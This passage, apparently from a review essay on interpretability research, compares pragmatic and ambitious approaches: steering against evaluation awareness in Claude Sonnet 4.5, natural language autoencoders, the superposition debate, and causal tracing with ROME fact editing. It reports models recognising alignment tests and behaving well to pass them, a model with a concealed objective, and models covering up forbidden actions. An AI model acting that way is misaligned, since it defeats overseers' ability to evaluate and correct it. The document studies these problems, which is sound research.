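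The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in invented situations where it could misbehave. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The DeepMind team says this was because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The score was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

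Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering instead of writing more realistic tests, which is hard partly because the model can often recognise text written by another language model. They recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other along the lines of "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction *v*, a difference in means with only one example on each side. During the alignment tests, the researchers subtracted a multiple of *v* from the model's activations. This reduced the model's recognition of the tests without eliminating it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

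Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a method anyone could have used years earlier. The method was useful on a commercial model shortly before release. Nanda and colleagues admit that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would make it easier to steer against an abstract concept such as evaluation awareness.

The 8% is harder to interpret than the 0%. Because *v* comes from only one pair of prompts, it contains every difference between them, including irrelevant ones. Nanda and colleagues say it might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. One way is to subtract *v* in conversations that the model already treats as real. If this only removes recognition of tests, it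 should change little there, but if it pushes the model towards misbehaviour, it should do so in those conversations too.

They also wonder whether the model was recognising fiction in general rather than tests, and they consider today's alignment tests contrived in many ways. So the example is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence that the true rate is near 8%.

The example supports simple methods much better than it supports choosing a proxy task first. The DeepMind team says that Lindsey's group usually takes an interesting behaviour and tries all sorts of things until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way.

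### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had been the laboratory most closely associated with the goal of fully understanding AI systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding them before they become overwhelmingly powerful. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the team had historically focused mainly on decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, its focus had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

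Lindsey's first reasons concern Anthropic's current needs. The company wants interpretability to explain misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will shape later models. It also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, which makes inspecting activations more urgent. Its models have also misbehaved outside the laboratory, for instance by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", and the public is owed an explanation.

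These reasons differ from most of DeepMind's. They would justify moving people to urgent work even if the older programme were going very well, and they don't imply that full understanding is impossible or that the earlier research was a mistake. Nanda and colleagues also mention new opportunities, but they give disappointment as a separate reason. The two kinds of reason are hard to separate completely. If decomposing networks had already produced tools good enough for investigating incidents, meeting the new needs might not have required such a large change of direction.

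Anthropic's team also still does basic research on how models reason and generalise. In June 2026, Der and colleagues there were still improving sparse autoencoders. In October, Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which translates the concepts in an activation into words by estimating how small changes at the activation's layer carry through the network. The new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

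### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The team included researchers from both sides of the earlier argument about sparse autoencoders. Subhash Kantamneni had led the study that found sparse autoencoder probes no better than simple ones, and Samuel Marks had defended the method.

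Like a sparse autoencoder, the tool compresses an activation into something readable and then tries to rebuild it. The readable part is a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of active latents. The researchers start with the model they want to study and make two further copies of it. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z*. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

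L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours the ones that lead to better reconstructions.

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers make this less likely by first training both on summaries of the text that the original model was processing, and then penalising large changes in how the verbalizer writes. After the training on summaries, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

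This is another reconstruction score, a kind of measure that DeepMind's team regretted relying on. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

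The researchers could also check an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they steered the model with the difference between the two. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

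Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the most relevant test, which uses the model with a concealed objective from the 2025 auditing game. This time the auditor was an AI agent with no access to the training data. With the new tool, the agent found the hidden motivation only 12–15% of the time. Without it, the agent succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. This result is worse for sparse autoencoders than losing another probing comparison, because discovery is supposed to be their strength.

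Anthropic also used the tool to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. The tool's explanations showed signs of this awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding. They showed signs of it in under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

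Nobody can verify these percentages, because nobody has independent access to what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed that the figure falls, as it should, when they rewrite a test to be more realistic. But the verbalizer is a capable language model, so if an activation contains enough information about a programming problem, the verbalizer might infer that the problem looks like a test even if the model under study had not. The difference between 26% and under 1% is probably meaningful, but the 26% should not be taken too literally.

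The tool's main known weakness is that it makes things up. One explanation of the rabbit poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Invented details usually fit the general theme. For example, the verbalizer might describe a passage about a dynasty by naming a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means. Claims about the text are easy to check, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder.

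The verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, which takes too much compute to read every token of a long transcript or monitor a model throughout training. Dubach adds in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the results depend on which layer is examined. He also worries that developers might reward models for explanations that look harmless, which would encourage models to satisfy the reader and make the tool less useful for audits.

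### The case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's statement, Leo Gao (2025) published the best-known defence of the older goal, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argued that full understanding was still worth pursuing. Gao was first author of OpenAI's paper on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, but here he gave only his personal opinion.

He first argues that behaviour may not reveal which explanation is correct, particularly if a model is scheming. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time. Each attempt gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

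He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't know when it will stop working. Understanding the reason gives them a better chance of building a method that lasts, or at least of noticing trouble early. The Sonnet 4.5 vector illustrates his worry. It worked, but its success doesn't show how much more capable a model can become before the vector fails.

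Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also test whether a circuit, meaning a small set of connected components, accounts for a behaviour by disabling everything outside it. He says the strictest tests researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. This makes progress hard to publish, but it also means the field is far from running out of things to measure.

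There has been progress on weaker tests. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model supplies the missing name in sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues have since explained roughly as complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits passed a somewhat stricter test.

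Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be simple inside, whereas the earlier group explained an existing one. Randomly chosen parts of the new models are also much harder to understand than the circuits the researchers picked out. He concedes that the approach itself cannot scale to the largest models, but he hopes that a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, the first and very small language model in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach researchers how to build an understandable GPT-2.

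A sceptical reader replied that full understanding is probably impossible because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change the answer. If the aim is only to get better evidence than simple methods provide, the reader saw little reason to call it ambitious. The objection is strong against the word "full" but weaker against the research, most of which the same reader liked, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different systems.

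Another reader gave what may be the best argument for Gao's side. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then use it to improve the model. The harder developers optimise against that signal, the more they reward models for hiding the behaviour from it. With a deeper understanding, developers could find and correct the cause of the behaviour, and the signal might be harder to evade. Dubach's worry about natural language autoencoders is a special case of this concern.

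### Whether major discoveries need a plan

Other critics thought the DeepMind team's whole way of choosing projects was wrong. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can rarely describe the payoff of the most important breakthroughs beforehand. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Researchers who must justify each project by its likely benefit within ten years may never start on the most valuable ones.

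The team answers, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. But they think interpretability researchers already do more of it than its value warrants, because it is enjoyable, so an additional researcher should probably do practical work. They also believe dangerous AI may arrive within two to five years, which leaves less time for discoveries to become useful.

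Newton and Darwin are limited evidence for curiosity-driven research, because people remember the undirected research that succeeded. The team's own bad year is not good evidence against it either. In 2024 the team spent much of its effort improving its score on a test that had only a weak connection to its goal. That is closer to a failure of the team's recommended method, measuring progress with an objective test, than to a failure of undirected exploration.

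Proxy tasks can fail in the same way. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements of intent, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test set and miss every serious deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how a proxy might differ from the real goal, but they do not say who should check or what evidence would show that a proxy had stopped working. Anthropic's alignment tests did stop working as a proxy, and the score of exactly 0% was suspicious enough to attract attention. If the rate had fallen gradually to 2% or 3% over several models, people might well have taken it for progress.

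### Whether the pragmatic turn could close the question too early

Some of the conditions that made sparse autoencoders so popular are present again. A few respected teams have announced a change of direction, and much of the argument for it depends on one success on Sonnet 4.5. The two laboratories did not reach their conclusions independently. DeepMind's main example was the work of Lindsey's team, and DeepMind's researchers thank both Lindsey and Marks in their statement for influencing their thinking. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had already complained that people dropped sparse autoencoders because of who told them to, and younger researchers could drop the goal of full understanding for the same reason.

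The field as a whole has not agreed with this change. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering models, compared with 30 to 60 in the survey's *Other interpretability* category, which includes explicitly pragmatic work. The categories are loose, and the estimates probably predate Anthropic's update. A headcount also understates the influence of teams that can study the most capable models before anyone else.

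The ambitious side has also gained support. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that networks are far easier to understand than most researchers had feared. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks with Cammarata's employer, the start-up Goodfire.

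The DeepMind team does not ask everyone to stop reverse-engineering models. It calls this work "one bet among several" and would welcome a complex method that demonstrably worked. Gao accepts that pragmatic methods bring quicker benefits. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to judge ambitious research before it has practical uses. Nanda and colleagues want it, like other research, to show results on practical tasks. Gao would count a more rigorous explanation of a small model as progress even if nobody could use it yet. The pragmatic view could do the most damage here if everyone adopted it, because research that needs ten years to become useful would look like a failure by DeepMind's standard for most of that time.

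The pragmatic view can be tested fairly soon. Nanda and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.5 as an example because they considered it one of the best available stand-ins for future models. Anthropic has since released much more capable models, and its researchers can test whether a direction from a single pair of prompts still works on them. If such methods fail as models improve, the laboratories will need people who have spent the intervening years trying to understand why.

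## Do neurons mix unrelated concepts? The superposition explanation and the 2026 challenge

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that understanding a network therefore required separating those concepts first. This belief rested on a circuit in an image model, experiments with tiny artificial networks, and failed attempts to label the neurons of language models. Nick Cammarata, who had helped produce some of this evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and much of the field had misread it.

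### The car circuit in *Zoom In*

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another circuit suggested that such mixing had a purpose. One layer contained a neuron dedicated to cars, which combined detectors for windows, wheels and bodywork. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

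The researchers interpreted this as a form of storage, which they called superposition. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, the dog neurons can carry the car signal without much confusion, and later layers can recover it from the combination, so the network would not need a separate neuron for cars.

### When packing pays

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the idea a mechanism. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly which features there were to represent. The network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to rebuild the original:

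h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss is the squared error, with more weight on the features that matter more.

In the smallest case, two features have to share a single number, *h*. Suppose each is present with strength 1 in a fraction *p* of the examples, independently of the other, and *b* is zero. If the network used *h* only for the first feature, it would miss the second whenever it occurred, for an average error of *p*. Or it could set h = x₁ − x₂, so that positive values represent the first feature and negative values the second. ReLU removes the unwanted negative output, so the network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both are present, they cancel and the network loses both. This happens in a fraction *p*² of the examples, each with an error of 2, so the average error is 2*p*².

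Packing is therefore better when 2*p*² is less than *p*, which means each feature is present less than half the time. For features present 1% of the time, it reduces the average error from 0.01 to 0.0002. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, packing helps only when *p* is below about 9%, because interference also damages the more important feature. Without ReLU, this kind of packing never helps, because the first feature alone would produce a false reading of −1 for the second, and the average error would be 2*p*.

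Larger toy models showed the same pattern. When features were always present, the network kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it represented more of them, arranging their directions in opposite pairs or in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

### What remained an inference

These experiments show that packing is possible and that ordinary training produces it under the right conditions, but not that packing causes the mixed neurons in InceptionV1 or in language models. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so nobody can check how many there are or how often they occur together. There may not even be a definite list. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team raised doubts of this kind in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Without a definite list, it is unclear what it would mean for a network to have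 more features than neurons.

Neurons can also look mixed for other reasons. Even in a network with exactly as many features as neurons, the neurons would look mixed if the feature directions didn't line up with individual neurons. A neuron might respond to one thing that people haven't recognised, or the tools for labelling it might be poor.

A participant in the discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* proposed splitting that statement into two claims. One is that neurons don't each do a single thing. The other is that the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, represents more things than it has dimensions. The participant then asked whether people wouldn't have predicted both without looking at any models. It would be rather surprising if training happened to give every neuron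 one job. Researchers were satisfied with so little direct evidence perhaps because superposition fitted what they already expected.

Results from language models in 2023 seemed to confirm it. The median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Yet in 2022, researchers at Anthropic had quickly formed a clear hypothesis for about 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model. The share of interpretable neurons evidently depended heavily on the model and the test. None of these studies established why the other neurons were hard to read.

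### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata now says that nothing later in InceptionV1 reads the car signal out of the dog neurons. If so, the storage interpretation fails, because it held that later layers could recover that signal. He thinks the circuit shows ordinary generalisation and composition. He and Olah published no other such circuit, and he has never seen another or heard of one from anyone else.

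The Goodfire researcher also thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. If he is right, other V shapes should activate the neuron too, which researchers can test.

His main experiment concerned InceptionV1's last layer, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with the same size and training data but with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron might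 respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

The comparison across sizes is the best evidence against superposition in this network, since packing should increase as space runs out. The result for the last layer is harder to generalise. InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 categories and has about 1,000 channels in that layer, so it had little need to pack anything there. This supports Cammarata's view that the original mixing of concepts was a training failure. But a language model has to represent far more than 1,000 concepts, so it might pack them even if an image classifier does not.

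His evidence for language models includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

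Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixed a fragment of spelling with home improvement.

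Under superposition, a network packs features together simply because they don't interfere, so researchers can learn almost nothing from a neuron's contents about how its concepts relate. Recursive generalization implies a reason for each combination, which researchers can look for. But people are good at finding connections between any two things, so they may see reasons that aren't there. Watching the order in which a neuron acquires its responses helps guard against this, and Cammarata says he has done so. The evidence would be more convincing still if people who did not know which responses belonged together could match them better than chance.

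### The companion study

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

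They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues then examined what each neuron does by tracing which earlier components activate it and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes", so two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

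Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Another test removed a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

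The last result is impressive, because an agent that can produce a record activation on purpose must have understood something about its cause. The 95% figure is less impressive, because telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easy, and a description could pass the test while missing most of the neuron's finer distinctions. A harder test would replace the random text with passages that resemble the real ones but don't activate the neuron.

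Like the work on sparse autoencoders, this study needs random controls. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics falsely detected social emotion in a dead fish. They warn that the problem Heap and colleagues found with random networks also affects many other interpretability methods, even causal ones. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. If a random mixture of neurons also had only a few modes, the small number would reflect how they group cases more than any property of neurons. Their headline figures for description and prediction don't include random-direction scores for comparison, so they show that the descriptions carry information but not that neurons score better than random directions.

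Some support comes from outside Goodfire, where Cammarata, Tigges and their co-authors work. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders did. They used this result to trace circuits directly through neurons. Arora and Wu also led the *AxBench* study.

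### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on how strictly "clean" is defined, as Cammarata acknowledges, and he describes the score as a rough guide. Counting neurons with two related jobs as clean raises the figure to 97%. A stricter judge might treat "iy" and "do it yourself" as separate jobs, however the neuron came to combine them, and get a much lower number.

Weak activations make the count harder. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a *Titanic* neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Critics had made a similar complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Tigges and colleagues have a better answer than Anthropic had then, because they measured how much the weak activations matter and found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of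 its activations.

That answer covers only the average case. As the sceptics had warned in the 2023 exchange about interpretability, a model can stop being able to do something important even if its average loss rises only slightly. Some rare and dangerous behaviour could still depend on the activations whose removal raised the loss by 2.9%. The older comparison with Anthropic's neurons is not quite fair either, because the 2023 rater also judged weak activations, and on a much smaller model. The results of 0 out of 14 and 90% therefore can't be compared directly.

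Part of the disagreement disappears if one looks at a neuron's effect on the model's output instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The two topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John.

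Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against superposition among neurons, because each neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream. A neuron that represented both cats and cars should therefore add something of both every time. The main limitation is that they read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which produces words, so they could have missed concepts that have no obvious word.

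### Other models and other texts

All of Tigges and colleagues' figures for sparsity come from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (ones without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

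| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8% in the companion study also excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the same limit.

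These results are compatible with the claim that a typical neuron is readable, since a larger model may be doing more at once. But they make the claim less useful for reading a whole computation. Nobody can look through 286,000 neurons for each token, even with perfect labels, so researchers would still need a way to select or summarise them.

Part of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet covered Goodfire's model, where the effect may be weaker because the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

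The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations should be tested on unusual text, because interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody expected. Suggested texts include patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, nonsense, strange tokens that disrupt models, system prompts and jailbreaks. A simple standard would be that an explanation must predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. An explanation based on a neuron that detects "Colorado" in a passage about Colorado may well fail that standard.

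Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The detection result is much like the one for sparse autoencoders, but neurons are already in the model and need no extra training, so doing slightly worse than a classifier is easier to accept.

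### Whether readable neurons rule out superposition

If Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, the claim that neurons mix unrelated things is mostly false, but the claim about the residual stream could still be true. His figures would support it. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, all of which write to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. At most 5,120 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another. Unless thousands of neurons write nearly the same thing, many of their directions must overlap.

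If neurons are already readable, the sparse autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which broke down a layer of neurons, had less to untangle than its designers believed. The sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet worked on the residual stream, where the original reason for using them still holds.

A network with interpretable neurons can also contain features that nobody has noticed. The Anthropic researchers who found 35% of neurons interpretable in 2022 raised the share to 60% by changing the function that computes a neuron's activation. They warned that the change might have made some neurons clearer by making other features harder to find. A network could also represent a concept as a pattern across hundreds of neurons, each with a sensible label. Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

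### Replies and interests

Other researchers mostly accepted that the work was interesting but disputed its importance. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the same summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an alignment theory non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda did not think it changed the outlook for interpretability much. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

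Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they are less incompatible than they sound. One can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Cammarata seems to agree in interviews, where he is more cautious. He says that some people have taken his claims too far and that they are not a full solution, although the essay's title suggests the stronger reading.

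Leo Gao has a stake in the question. If the neurons in ordinary networks were already readable, his group's specially trained simple models would be less necessary, but his goal of fully understanding a network would be more realistic.

Goodfire has a stake too, because its business depends on people believing that AI models can be understood. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, whose backers include Anthropic. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published six days after the companion study, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire's interest is a good reason for people with no commercial stake to check the central estimate, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.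 That interest doesn't make the results wrong, though, and it doesn't obviously favour neurons over other units, since Goodfire had earlier built its own work on Llama 3 around sparse autoencoders.

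## Where a language model stores facts: causal tracing and editing

Even if nearly every neuron has a readable label, researchers may not know which parts of a model hold a particular piece of knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) seemed to have worked this out for simple facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They traced facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower to a model's middle layers, then changed the facts by editing weights there. Eleven months later, another group reported that how well an edit works is almost unrelated to where tracing finds the fact.

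### Causal tracing

A transformer computes a separate activation, or state, for every token at every layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block, which contains the layer's neurons, processes each token separately. Causal tracing estimates which states carry a fact. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it works like this:

1. The model reads the prompt normally and answers "Paris". The researchers save every state.
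2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. They keep the noise but replace one damaged state, at one token and one layer, with the saved version. The model continues from there.

They repeat the third step for every token and layer. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 90% in the normal run, 10% with the noise and 50% after restoring one state. The tracing effect of that state is 40 percentage points, or half of the 80 points the noise removed.

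Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored the contributions of MLP blocks and attention separately at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP blocks and was only 1.6 for attention.

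"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. It also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Why editing seemed to confirm the location

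Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by altering one matrix, *W*, in one MLP block. ROME treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researchers record the block's internal activity at the end of the tower's name, averaged over several contexts, and use this as the key *k*. They then search for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when the block outputs it, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the tower. The new matrix is:

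W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying this matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

Editing GPT-2 XL made the new answer more likely than the old one for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the correct answer was still more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues describe on their project page an edited model that treated the tower as being in Rome when asked about travelling there from Berlin.

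They also tried editing at other tokens and layers, and edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where the tracing effects had been largest. They took this to confirm that the facts were stored there. The test was reasonable, since the edits could have failed. But it compared averages over many facts, so it did not show whether a fact that traces to layer 18 is easier to edit at layer 18 than at layer 6.

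### Hase and colleagues' test

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers, applied ROME separately at nine layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer.

The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero at most layers, and −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

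The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, but probably mostly because of failures at the last tested layer. Average success was above 96% at every other layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing added only 2.4 percentage points even for paraphrased prompts, where the layer explained just 27.9% of the variation. And if edits succeed at almost every layer, success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

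Perhaps replacing a fact was simply the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four others, which for the Eiffel Tower would be:

- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- **Fact erasure:** make "Paris" less likely.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Paris" more likely.
- **Fact forcing:** make the model answer "Paris" even with the noise.

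Across these variants and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most for fact forcing, which resembles tracing most closely and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Restricting the test to the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces did not help either.

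Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer can store any fact is a partial defence of causal tracing. If it is true, we would not expect tracing to identify the best middle layer for each fact. But edits to layers 4 to 9, the usual editing range, also changed many facts that tracing had placed outside that range, for example in layers 16 to 20.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

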